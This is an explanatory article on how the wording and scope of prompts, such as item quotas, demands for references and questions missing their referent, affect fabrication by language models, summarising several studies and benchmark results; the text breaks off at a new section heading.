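# How the wording and scope of a prompt affect fabrication by language models

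## What fabrication is and how a prompt can affect it

Fabrication is content that a language model presents as fact although nothing real corresponds to it, such as a paper nobody wrote, a court ruling no judge gave or a software package that does not exist. Language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are programs that have learned from a very large body of text which words tend to follow which. A model describes an invented paper as fluently as a real one, often with plausible authors and a plausible year, so a reader who does not look it up is unlikely to notice. How often models fabricate depends on the model, the subject and the request. Users control the request, including how many items they ask for, how much they specify, whether they demand sources and how firmly they state what they already believe.

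A fabrication presents something that doesn't exist as real, whereas an ordinary mistake gets something wrong about a thing that exists. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give an example of each in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it made the ordinary mistake of answering "2" or "3", when there is one. They also asked three popular chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and all three gave a wrong title. DeepSeek fabricated a dissertation called "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", supposedly from Harvard in 2005, which Kalai never wrote.

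Most researchers use the word "hallucination" for both incorrect facts and fabricated entities. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, lists these separately, along with output that contradicts a text the user supplied. An example of the latter is a summary that says the US drug regulator rejected a vaccine when the article says it approved it. Many experiments do not separate these kinds, so a "hallucination rate" may count wrong dates, invented books or both. The rate also depends on the unit counted. If an answer contains ten references and one is invented, the fabrication rate is 10% for citations and 100% for answers.

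### Memory, retrieval and abstention

A model answers from memory when it uses only what it learned in training. Retrieval means finding documents, for instance by a web search, and giving them to the model before or while it answers. A model that searches still needs memory to decide what to search for. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), in which the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis announced a test of factual knowledge, gives the example of a user who asks about "MCP", meaning the Model Context Protocol. A model that does not know the term may search for "Multi Client Persistence" instead and find documents about the wrong subject.

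Developers train a language model in two stages. The first produces a base model, which has learned only to continue text. The second, post-training, teaches it to follow instructions and give answers that raters like, producing the model that people talk to. The two models can differ in how well their confidence matches their accuracy. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The base model was well calibrated, meaning that when it gave an answer a 70% probability, that answer was right about 70% of the time. The match was worse after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training.

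Either kind of model can abstain, which means declining to answer, saying "I don't know" or asking for missing information. Coverage is the share of prompts that the model answers. A model that always abstains never fabricates but is useless, so every claim that some wording reduces fabrication also needs a figure for the change in coverage.

### Why a model guesses

Kalai and colleagues explain fabrication in parts, one for each stage of training, and the first part concerns facts that follow no pattern. A model can learn to spell because spelling has regularities, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday from their name. If the training text never mentions the date, or mentions it once in an obituary, the model learns what birthdays look like but not when that person was born.

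They make this precise by comparing two tasks: producing true statements, and sorting statements into true and false. Any model that does the first can serve for the second, since one can label a statement "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above a fixed threshold. Try this sorter on a mixture, half of it true statements from the training distribution and half random plausible falsehoods. The model's own error rate then obeys

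error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid statements, |E| the number of plausible false ones, and δ a measure of miscalibration that ordinary base-model training tends to keep small. For birthdays |V|/|E| is tiny, because each person has 364 wrong dates against one right one. On dates that the model has never seen, the sorter can do little better than a coin toss, so the sorting error is near one half and the bound on the model's error rate is near 1. One consequence is easy to state: if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong.

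The result is a lower bound under idealised conditions, including error-free training text and a single way to write each fact. Kalai and colleagues expect real conditions to be worse. The bound applies only to calibrated base models. It doesn't rule out a program that answers from a fixed list of questions and answers, says "I don't know" to everything else, and so never hallucinates. By contrast, Cossio reports a theorem from earlier work that every computable language model must hallucinate on some inputs. The claims conflict largely because they use different definitions of hallucination. The theorem gives each question one correct output and counts anything else as a hallucination, even an honest "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues count abstention as valid, which is the more useful convention for anyone writing prompts.

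Kalai and colleagues argue that post-training does not teach models to abstain because of how tests are scored. Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right expects 0.1 points from guessing and nothing from abstaining. Guessing has the higher expected score whenever the chance of being right is above zero. If two models have the same knowledge, the one that always guesses will therefore rank above the one that admits uncertainty on every such test. Of ten widely used benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit but may still rate an abstention below a passable answer that contains hallucinations.

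The best policy for when to guess depends on how answers are scored. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one, and abstaining scores zero, a model with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1, from guessing. Guessing therefore beats abstaining only when *p* is above one half. Kalai and colleagues also propose stating a confidence threshold in the question itself, which is a form of instruction to abstain.

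The arithmetic is sound. Applying it to actual products is less certain, because that assumes developers in effect train their models to do well on these benchmarks. The assumption is plausible, given how prominently they advertise the scores, but the paper infers it from how the tests work and reports no experiment in which only the scoring changes. An anecdote in the same paper shows how strong the tendency to guess can be. When DeepSeek-V3 was asked for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to respond only if it knew, it gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

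### Errors from ignorance and errors despite knowledge

Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, separate errors that a model makes because it lacks a fact from errors on facts that it has. They judged whether a model knew a fact by its answers. They asked three small open models (Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B) short trivia questions from two public collections, in a plain, direct form. If a model consistently failed, they classed the fact as unknown to it. If it consistently succeeded, they asked again with prompts that had the same meaning but a different setting, and looked for questions that it now got wrong.

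They found such questions in all three models, though the questions differed from one model to another. To check whether the classification reflected a real difference, they used steering, a technique that alters a model's internal activations while it produces an answer. Steering cannot supply a missing fact, so it should help only where the knowledge is present. It cut errors by as much as 22% on known facts and by less than 8% on unknown ones. The gap supports the distinction, though the smaller reduction suggests that some facts classed as unknown were present in the models.

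Simhi and colleagues then sorted errors by the model's certainty, measured from its internals. Both base and post-trained models made confident errors despite having the knowledge to answer correctly, at rates of 9% to 43%. Some existing remedies that do well on average did disproportionately badly on these cases. A method that makes a model abstain when its certainty is low will miss these errors.

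If the model has the fact, a better prompt may bring out the right answer. Otherwise no prompt can, and the best outcome is for the model to abstain. The evidence is limited to small models. The study also counts any departure from the answer key as a hallucination, so most of what it measures is probably ordinary mistakes about trivia rather than invented entities.

### Three hypotheses about the request

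Three features of a prompt could plausibly push a model from abstaining towards inventing.

A prompt can lead to fabrication by asking for more than the model knows. If a user asks for ten papers on a narrow subject and the model can recall only four, it can stop at four and disappoint the user, or fill the remaining places with invented titles that sound right. If the scoring argument carries over to lists, the model will tend to fill them, and the fabrication rate per item should rise as the number requested exceeds the number of real items the model remembers.

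Another is that the prompt requires no source. Much everyday advice rests on this idea, assuming that a demand for citations will limit the model to what it has read. But a citation from memory is one more arbitrary fact to recall, with authors, a title and a year that follow no pattern, so the demand could add fabrications instead of removing them. Pasting in a document and telling the model to rely on it is a different request, and there is no reason to expect the same result.

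A prompt may also present a matter as settled. The question of *why* a certain treaty failed, for example, presupposes that the treaty existed and failed. Answers to such questions in training data mostly accept the premise, so a model is more likely to generate an answer that accepts it than one that doesn't. Cossio lists an "overly confirmatory tendency" among the prompt-related causes of hallucination.

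These are hypotheses, and they are hard to test separately. A request for "the five landmark studies proving" some effect sets a quota, asks for references and asserts that the effect is real. Comparing it with an open question that does none of these things would not show which feature caused any additional fabrication.

### Counting errors when a model may abstain

The choice of measure matters. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 60 correctly and 40 wrongly. The experimenter then adds a sentence to the prompt that allows the model to say "I don't know". The model now answers 50 of the questions, 40 correctly and 10 wrongly, and abstains on the rest.

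| Measure | Must answer | May abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 100% | 50% |
| Correct answers | 60 | 40 |
| Wrong answers per prompt | 40% | 10% |
| Error rate among attempted answers | 40% | 20% |
| Score with 1 point for right, 0 otherwise | 60 | 40 |
| Score with 1 point off for each wrong answer | 20 | 30 |

The new wording cuts the number of errors by three quarters and halves the error rate among the answers a user sees. The second figure is the more careful one to report, but neither accounts for the 20 correct answers that the user no longer gets. Whether the trade is worth it depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, which is why the wordings rank in opposite order in the last two rows of the table.

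Only a fall in the error rate among attempted answers shows that the model abstained more often on questions it would have gotten wrong than on those it would have gotten right. If the model had abstained on 50 of the 100 questions at random, it would have kept 30 right answers and 20 wrong ones. The share of prompts with wrong answers would have fallen from 40% to 20%, but the error rate among attempted answers would have stayed at 40%.

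Some studies report odds ratios instead. The odds of an error among attempted answers are 40 to 60 (0.67) without the option to abstain and 10 to 40 (0.25) with it. Dividing the second by the first gives an odds ratio of about 0.38, where 1 would mean no difference. The error rate in this example fell by half, from 40% to 20% of attempted answers, so an odds ratio of 0.38 does not mean that errors fell to 38% of their former rate.

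### Why one pair of prompts proves little

Articles on prompting often show a bad prompt with a fabricated answer beside a good prompt with a sound one. Such a pair is weak evidence that the wording made the difference, because answers can differ even when the prompt stays the same. The three different birthdays from DeepSeek-V3, for example, all came from the same prompt.

Even without that randomness, results for single questions are unstable. The 2025 paper *On the Role of Prompt Multiplicity in LLM Hallucination Evaluation* found that on some tests, such as the medical benchmark Med-HALT, more than half of the responses switched between correct and incorrect depending on the prompt. Earlier evaluations missed this problem because overall accuracy barely changed.

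Two wordings can be equally accurate overall and still differ on many individual questions. Suppose each gets 60 of 100 questions right, but only 34 of those are the same questions. Each wording then gets 26 right that the other gets wrong, so switching wordings changes whether 52 answers are correct. A writer who picks one of those 52 questions as an example will recommend whichever wording got it right. To show that a feature of the prompt matters, an experimenter has to test it on many questions, preferably in several phrasings, and compare the averages.

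### How much current models differ

Models also differ in how readily they guess when given the same prompts. The most current figures come from *AA-Omniscience*, a test that Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) built for Artificial Analysis. It originally had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains, including law, health and software engineering. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the current version, 1.1, has 3,000 open-ended questions, and each model takes it once without tools, so it has to answer from memory.

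Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as incorrect answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and abstentions. A rate of 59% therefore does not mean that 59% of a model's answers are false. In the invented example above, the rate would be 100% for the model that must answer (40 out of 40) and 17% for the one that may abstain (10 out of 60).

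Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model, at 59% on this measure in November 2026 and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol at 55%, both at maximum reasoning effort. Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) had put Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 50%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 11% and Gemini 4 Argon at 4%. If benchmark scoring does push models towards guessing, some developers have evidently found ways to counter this.

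A model that knows more does not necessarily have a lower hallucination rate. GPT-6.2 Astra gets the second-largest share of questions right, after Claude Fable 5.2. Fable gets 79% right and has a net score (right answers minus wrong ones) of 67, which implies that it answers about 12% of all questions wrongly, or somewhat more than half of those it did not get right. Caution can also reduce the number of right answers. Carbon's accuracy was 10 points higher than Argon's, while its hallucination rate was 11%, compared with Argon's 4%. That means Carbon gave about ten more right answers per hundred questions and two or three more wrong ones, which is a worthwhile tradeoff for most purposes.

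The rates also depend on the test and the model's settings. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported a rate of 15% for Argon on the earlier version of the test. The revised version, which removed questions that had become too easy, lowered Argon's rate to 4% but hardly changed GPT-6 Astra's. Carbon's rate is 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort. A comparison of prompts therefore has to use the same model, settings and questions.

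For the earlier version, the hallucination rates of 51% for GPT-6 Astra and 15% for Argon can be converted into the plainer measures, because Artificial Analysis also gives the models' accuracy, which was 63% and 50%. Leaving partial answers aside, GPT-6 Astra was wrong on about 19% of all questions and Argon on 7% or 8%. Among attempted answers, the error rates were about 23% and 13%. GPT-6 Astra does worse on both measures, but the gap is much smaller than the one between the hallucination rates. On those questions, a better-worded prompt could remove at most about 19 wrong answers per hundred questions from GPT-6 Astra and 7 or 8 from Argon.

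## Asking for more items than the model knows

A prompt can ask for more items than exist, or for more than the model can recall even though enough exist. The Olympic rings have five colours, so nobody can truthfully list 25. Researchers have written thousands of papers on graph neural networks, so a request for 15 is reasonable, but a small model may recall only a few.

If a model recalls *k* real items and always supplies the *N* items requested, the share of wrong items is 1 − *k*/*N* whenever *N* is larger than *k*. A model that recalls five real papers makes no errors on a request for five, but it gets half the items wrong on a request for ten and three quarters wrong on a request for 20, although its knowledge is the same each time. Real models don't follow this formula exactly, because they recall some items reliably and others only occasionally, and some models stop early.

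### Lists of 25 with at most 15 true answers

Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024), in *From Loops to Oops*, asked language models for more items than a truthful answer could contain. They collected 95 questions about well-known facts, each with at most 15 true answers according to the main text and at most 10 according to an appendix. Each prompt was the start of a list, such as "The following 25 colors are in the Olympic rings", with the number 1 on the next line. The model continued the text, always choosing the most likely next word. A program then labelled each item, up to 25 per list, as correct, wrong or a repetition of an earlier item. In manually checked samples, its output was right more than 95% of the time.

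When asked for 25 planets in the solar system, one model listed the eight planets, then Pluto, Ceres, Pallas, Vesta and Juno, and repeated the last four names until it reached 25. Ivgi and colleagues count Pluto and the four others as hallucinations. All five are real objects, so these are mistakes about what counts as a planet, not fabrications. The study's figures mix the two kinds of error.

Other lists followed the same order. Pythia-12B, a base model, almost always gave correct items first, then wrong ones, then repetitions. To test whether this could be chance, Ivgi and colleagues compared each list with random shuffles of its items. For all 14 models in the comparison, the probability of getting an order this regular by chance was below one in 100 million. Part of the order comes from how items are labeled, since an item can only count as a repetition after it has appeared once, but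 the labeling doesn't force correct items to come before wrong ones. Someone who gets an overlong list from such a model therefore has reason to trust the earlier items more than the later ones.

The eight Pythia models learned from the same text in the same way and differ mainly in their number of parameters, the adjustable values that store what a model has learned. The small models quickly ran out of facts and began repeating themselves. The large ones repeated themselves less and gave more correct items, but also more wrong ones. Longer training had the same effect, as did post-training in most models. Users therefore get more correct items, but the errors are harder to notice because a plausible wrong item takes more checking than an obvious repetition.

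Ivgi and colleagues then tested questions that had no true answers. They took 100 list questions about real subjects, such as the manga artist Ryoichi Ikegami, and replaced each subject with a made-up name. One of the new prompts was for 25 manga by the invented artist Haru Tanemura. No Pythia model abstained. In models with fewer than a billion parameters, about 15% of the answers were new inventions. In larger models, the share was above 30%, and fewer answers were repetitions.

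### Removing the number and asking for certainty

Ivgi and colleagues reran the 95 questions without asking for a set number of items, using prompts such as "The following colors are in the Olympic rings:", and the models still gave wrong items. From the smaller to the larger Pythia models, average repetitions per list fell from 16.4 to 9.7, while average wrong items rose from 2.9 to 6.2. Those figures compare models, not prompts, so they don't show how many errors asking for 25 items had caused. The test is also hard for base models, because nothing in particular leads them to end a list. Chatbots are trained to finish their answers, so dropping the quota might help them more.

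Ivgi and colleagues began each prompt to post-trained models with a sentence telling the model to complete the list with "facts you are sure of" and to stop when it could recall no more. Nearly all the models gave more wrong items with this sentence than without it. Ivgi and colleagues suggest that the models were, in effect, "sure" of the items they made up.

The wording may also explain the result. The new sentence was added to the old prompt, so the request for 25 items remained and contradicted the instruction to stop. The new sentence also began with "Complete", which a model could easily treat as an order to finish the list. The experiment is good evidence against adding a request for certainty to a prompt that still contains a quota. It is weaker evidence about asking for certainty in general, which is only one of many ways to tell a model that it may abstain.

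Base models don't follow instructions well, so Ivgi and colleagues gave them examples instead. Each prompt began with three finished lists that were labeled as having 25 items but stopped when the true answers ran out. The list of 25 moons of Mars, for example, contained only Phobos and Deimos. Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 models often followed the examples and ended their lists early. Pythia and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models improved only slightly and still gave more than seven wrong items per list on average. Where the examples worked, they were much more effective than the instruction, though the two tests used different versions of the models.

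These models are old and mostly small. The largest have 70 billion parameters, and the newest date from 2024. The post-trained version of Llama 3 70B, one of the strongest in the study, already behaved differently from the rest. It gave fewer items of every kind, often because it ended the list or changed the subject, but roughly half of the items it gave were wrong. The study is the best evidence on how accuracy declines over the course of a list, but its counts of wrong items do not apply to current chatbots.

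### Five, ten or fifteen references

Ordinary quotas also lead to fabrication when the items are hard to remember. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) asked nine open models for 5, 10 or 15 academic references from memory. Across 50 computer science topics and eight citation styles, they requested 12,000 references per model, or 108,000 in all. The models supplied about that many, so they met their quotas almost every time.

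Chen and colleagues looked up every reference in OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research. They used a model with web search to recheck references that did not match fully, because the catalogue might lack some real works. Two experts reviewed 200 of the final verdicts and agreed with 93% of them.

In all nine models, the share of correct titles fell each time the quota rose. For Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, a post-trained model from Alibaba, it was 55.2% with a quota of 5, 43.1% with 10 and 34.4% with 15, or about 2.8, 4.3 and 5.2 correct titles per list. Raising the quota from 10 to 15 therefore yielded less than one additional correct title but more than four additional wrong ones. Each quota was a separate run, so the list of 15 may differ from the list of 10 from the first entry onwards.

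| Correct titles per list | Quota of 5 | Quota of 10 | Quota of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 2.8 | 4.3 | 5.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 2.3 | 4.3 | 6.0 |
| Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct | 2.6 | 4.3 | 5.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen2.5-14B | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.6 |

The decline is much smaller in some models than in others. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an older relative of the first model, started lower, at 45.8%, but still got 40.2% of titles right when asked for 15. Its last five references added about 1.7 correct titles. The weakest model in the study, in the bottom row, got so few titles right in a list of five that the extra titles in a longer list were almost all wrong.

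Chen and colleagues also found that, across all models and quotas, the first two references had the fewest errors. The error rate jumped at the third reference and then stayed roughly level. This alone would make longer lists less accurate on average, because the first two references make up a smaller share of a list of 15 than of a list of five.

As a rough calculation, suppose that the first two titles from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct have one fixed chance of being right and all later titles have another. Chances of about 92% and 31% match the results for quotas of 5 and 10. They predict 5.9 correct titles in a list of 15, and the actual figure was 5.2. Most of the decline is therefore consistent with a longer list adding weak references at the end. The rest arises either because the last references are even worse or because a high quota also harms the early ones, and the averages can't separate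 these explanations. If the added weak references account for nearly all of the decline, a user who asks for five references gets about the same five that would have headed a list of 15. The smaller quota then helps by leaving fewer bad references to weed out.

A correct title is also a lenient standard. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct got every field right, including authors, year, venue and DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication), in 6.8% of its references with a quota of 5 and 3.1% with a quota of 15. That is about one fully correct reference in every three lists of five, and slightly less than one in every two lists of 15. All the models got authors wrong more often than any other field. Many of the flawed references are only partly fabricated, because a real title with the wrong authors still points to a real paper.

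How many items a user can safely ask for depends on the subject. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's title accuracy ranged from near zero on some of the 50 topics to over 90% on others, so a request for 15 papers may be well within its knowledge on one topic and far beyond it on another. The user usually can't tell which in advance. Citation style made almost no difference, with error rates in the eight styles falling within four percentage points of each other for every field.

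The study covers only computer science and open models of modest size, and the models had to fill in a fixed template for each reference. Every prompt asked for references, so the study also can't measure the effect of asking for citations compared with not asking. But it is more direct evidence on quotas than the experiment with 25 planets, because it varies the quota while keeping the topic and the model the same.

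### Lists that nobody could complete

Some prompts ask for more items than meet a stated condition but explicitly let the model decline. *HALOGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) includes 1,084 such prompts in a larger test of hallucination. One asks the model to "List 2 continents that contain the letter 'v'", although no continent does, and ends by telling it to write "no response" if it cannot answer. Ravichander and colleagues counted any other reply as a failure to abstain and then measured how many of the listed items did not meet the condition.

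GPT-4 still answered 39% of the prompts when given this option, and on average 65% of the items in those answers were wrong. Response rates varied widely among the 14 models, all from 2023 and 2024, with Mistral 7B answering 33% of the prompts and RedPajama 3B answering 99%. The rate did not consistently rise or fall with model size, since Llama 2 answered 50% in its 7-billion-parameter version, 95% in the 13-billion version and 80% in the 70-billion version. Ravichander and colleagues did not run the same prompts without the option, so the results don't show how many more answers the models would have given.

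Another part of the same test suggests that the impossible quota doesn't explain all the wrong items. The prompts in that part asked how many items satisfy a condition, such as planets that start with M, and told the model to list every one. These prompts had correct answers and set no quota.

| Model | Impossible quota: prompts answered | Impossible quota: wrong items | No quota: wrong items |
|---|---|---|---|
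| GPT-4 | 39% | 65% | 63% |
| GPT-3.5 | 38% | 68% | 66% |
| Llama 3 70B | 55% | 74% | 69% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 81% | 87% | 65% |
| Llama 3 8B | 52% | 80% | 86% |

Eleven of the 14 models gave a higher share of wrong items when the prompt set an impossible quota, but for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 the difference was only two percentage points. These models were bad at lists of this kind with or without a quota, probably in part because they process text in chunks of several letters and often misjudge spelling, for example when counting the Ds in DEEPSEEK. The comparison is rough, because the prompts differ in more than the quota and the models declined to answer many of the impossible ones.

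The items are also mostly real. A model that offers Africa as a continent with a "v" in its name has made a mistake about a real place. The impossible lists are a good measure of how often a model goes along with a request it should have turned down, but a weaker measure of how many things a quota leads it to invent.

### Long lists of real answers

A test from October 2026 suggests that long lists are not risky in themselves, even if quotas cause errors. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran (2026), in *ListQA*, asked 34 models 9,045 questions whose answers are lists. Human annotators wrote the questions from Wikipedia tables. One example is "Which films won the Silwerskerm Award for Best Feature Film between 2017 and 2022?", which has four films as its answer. Some questions also ask for details about each item, such as who received an award and whether they won.

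The main score, F1, combines precision, the share of the listed items that are right, and recall, the share of the true items that the model listed. In the example about films, one model named three of the four winners and added "Wonderlus", which was nominated but did not win, so its precision, recall and F1 were all 75%. Unlike low precision, a low F1 can come from missing items as well as wrong ones.

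Models typically scored only 1 to 3 points lower on questions with four or more true answers than on questions with exactly three. Scores were fairly stable from four items to eight. Asking for further details about each item lowered scores far more. GPT-5.4, for instance, scored 44.5 on plain lists and 24.9 on lists with details.

This does not conflict with the results on references, because ListQA varies the number of true answers and sets no fixed quota. Suppose a model recalls 40% of the true items on any question. It will find 1.2 items on average when there are three and 3.2 when there are eight. Raising the quota on the same question, however, requires more answers without adding to what the model knows. If the model recalls 3.2 of the eight true items and the prompt requires 15, at least 11 or 12 answers will be wrong.

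The instructions given to the models in ListQA stated that every answer has between three and ten items. The lower limit works as a small quota for a model that recalls only one or two. But every answer does have at least three items, and a model that recalls three real ones can stop there. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran also compared different questions rather than longer and shorter versions of the same one. The subjects with longer tables may be better known, which would make the harm from length look smaller than it is.

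The test does little to encourage models to list only the items they know. One model named two of the four songs by the singer Dua Lipa that had received a certain nomination, and it added nothing false. Its F1 score was 67%, but it got zero for format because its list had fewer than three items. The scoring also gives no credit for abstaining. Using the benchmark as a training target would therefore reward guessing, a fault that Kalai and colleagues criticise in other tests.

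Even recent models do poorly on these lists from memory. GPT-5.4 had the best score without extended reasoning, 36.5. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which reasons before it answers, had the best score overall, 60.7. Both models are from the first half of 2026, and their developers have since released stronger ones.

Supplying the Wikipedia page that held the answer helped far more than reasoning did. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran found gains of 34 to 65 points across nine models. Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 34.6 to 84.7, and Gemma 4 31B, a much smaller open model, rose from 16.0 to 80.5. For GPT-5.4 mini, the page added 49 points, compared with nine from reasoning. The models could evidently compile a list when given the facts. However, the experiment supplied exactly the right page, which a search engine will not always find.

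### Checking each item with a separate question

A user who has no such page can still ask about each item separately and delete those that fail. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, turned this idea into a procedure in which one model performs every step from memory. The model drafts an answer, writes questions to test its claims, answers those questions, and revises the draft.

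In their main example, the user asks for politicians born in New York, and the draft includes Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg. When the model then answers where each was born, it gives Chicago for Clinton and Boston for Bloomberg, so neither appears in the final list. The procedure works on errors that a model makes despite having the relevant knowledge, a kind of error that Simhi and colleagues also found on trivia questions. If the model has never learned where a politician was born, its answer to the follow-up question is also a guess.

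Dhuliawala and colleagues tested this on 56 questions of the form "Who are some [profession]s who were born in [city]?" They used Llama 65B, a base model, prompted with worked examples of the task. Without checking, the average list had 0.59 correct names and 2.95 wrong ones, so 17% of the names were right. With checking, it had 0.38 correct names and 0.68 wrong ones, so 36% were right. Checking reduced the number of wrong names by more than three quarters, but it also reduced the number of correct names by about a third.

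The loss of correct items was much smaller on a second set of 55 questions, which asked for things like Mexican animated horror films or orchids found only in Vietnam. On these questions, the best version of the procedure cut the average number of wrong items from 4.05 to 1.52, while the average number of correct items fell only from 0.55 to 0.52. Neither set of prompts specified a number of items, so the final list could be shorter than the draft. A prompt that required ten names after checking would encourage the model to replace the ones it had just deleted.

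The procedure works better when the model cannot see its draft while answering the follow-up questions. In the simplest version, the model wrote the questions and answers together, with the draft in view, and 29% of the names in the first test were right. Hiding the draft raised this to 36%. Dhuliawala and colleagues explain that a model tends to repeat false statements that are already in its text. Anyone imitating the method should therefore ask each question in a new conversation and use open questions like theirs, such as "Where was Michael Bloomberg born?", which don't hint at the answer that would support the draft.

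More thinking in general is not a substitute. Dhuliawala and colleagues also asked Llama 2 70B Chat, a post-trained model, the same questions about birthplaces with and without the phrase "Let's think step by step". The phrase made the lists longer, mostly by adding wrong names. The number of correct names per list rose from 0.55 to 0.75, and the number of wrong ones rose from 3.93 to 8.92. Reasoning models from 2026 are a different case because their developers have trained them to reason. In ListQA, reasoning raised the scores of all eight models that Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran tested with and without it.

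Chain-of-Verification is three years old, and tests of it on list questions using models from 2025 or 2026 are hard to find. Later work mostly covers other tasks. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) trains models of 2 to 12 billion parameters to check their own answers, but it uses trivia questions with a single answer. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that in specialised fields such as engineering, a model using Chain-of-Verification without outside data may confirm its own wrong answers. The same problem applies to rare books and obscure papers, which are the items most likely to be wrong in a long list.

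Checking against documents avoids that problem. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), a system answered medical questions from official guidelines, checked each claim and corrected those that failed. An audit found 284 hallucinations in the first drafts and genuine errors in 32 final answers (1.7%). The first figure counts hallucinations and the second counts answers, so the ninefold drop is only approximate. The audit also concluded that two separate checkers had both wrongly rejected a claim in 113 cases. A user who deletes every item that fails a check will therefore lose some good ones, even when the checker has the right document.

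## Leaving out what the question refers to

A question is underspecified when it leaves out information that a model needs to answer it. "How old was the president when he died?" has different answers for Abraham Lincoln and John F. Kennedy, and even a model that can give both ages can't tell which one the user wants. The question leaves out its referent, the particular person or thing it is about. A broad request isn't necessarily underspecified. For example, a user who asks for a short history of Portugal has made clear which country they mean.

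When a question doesn't specify what it refers to, a model can respond with a clarifying question. Otherwise it has to choose a referent, which its answer may or may not identify.

### The same question with and without its referent

For *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) took 142 factual questions from public tests and wrote a second version of each that left out what the question referred to but kept the same expected answer. "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" They registered their hypotheses and analysis plan before scoring any answers, which makes it harder to pick an analysis afterwards because it gives a favourable result. Because every question appears in both versions, a difference in results can't come from one set of questions being harder.

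Five open models answered both versions from memory: Google's Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super. Together they gave 710 replies to each version. The counts below are calculated from the percentages Sadi and colleagues report.

| | Full question | Referent removed |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 425 (59.9%) | 226 (31.8%) |
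| Wrong answers | 273 (38.5%) | 245 (34.5%) |
| Asked for clarification or declined | 12 (1.7%) | 239 (33.7%) |
| Error rate among attempted answers | 39.1% | 52.0% |

When the questions left out what they referred to, the models asked for clarification or declined about a third of the time and guessed otherwise. More than half of the guesses were wrong. The models still gave a tenth fewer wrong answers in total than they had to the full questions, because they attempted only 471 answers instead of 698. Right answers fell by almost half, so errors made up a larger share of the answers.

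The paired results show two changes that nearly cancel out, which helps to explain why the number of errors hardly changed. In 469 cases, a model answered both versions of a question. It was right only on the full version in 97 of these and right only on the reduced version in 20, so guessing added a net 77 errors. In another 229 cases, a model answered the full version but asked or declined when given the reduced one. About 106 of those full-version answers had been wrong, so asking or declining removed about 106 errors.

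The rise from 39.1% to 52.0% probably understates the harm, because the questions on which the models abstained were somewhat harder than the rest. The models had got about 46% of them wrong when the wording was complete. On the 469 questions that they answered both times, removing the referent raised the error rate from about 36% to 52%.

Sadi and colleagues report that the odds of an error are 1.69 times as high overall when the referent is missing, and 4.12 times as high in a statistical model that compares each question with itself. The overall figure is lower because it includes many questions that are so easy or so hard that the wording doesn't affect the result.

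The five models produced clarifying questions at similar rates, from 32% to 36%, but their guesses differed in accuracy. Removing the referent raised Gemma 3 27B's error rate from 41.7% to 60.0%, but Nemotron 3 Super's only from 40.7% to 43.5%.

The table also shows that adding the missing name nearly doubled the number of right answers but did not reduce the number of wrong ones, because the models then answered almost everything. Completing a question therefore does little to prevent false statements unless the model also abstains when it doesn't know the answer.

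### Guesses that look like ordinary answers

A guess does less harm if the user can recognise it as one. Sadi and colleagues had raters mark each answer as hedged ("I think", "might"), plainly stated or emphatic. Hedges appeared in 27.3% of the wrong answers to reduced questions and 22.3% of the wrong answers to full questions, a difference that could be due to chance. Only 27 of the 471 attempted answers to reduced questions (5.7%) named the assumed referent or mentioned that something was missing. This count came from a search for particular phrases, so it may omit answers with unusual wording.

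Hedging was a weak sign of error. Across both versions, 64.0% of hedged answers were wrong, compared with 40.2% of the others. But three quarters of the wrong answers had no hedge, so a user who checked only the hedged answers would miss them.

### Relabelled answers and artificial questions

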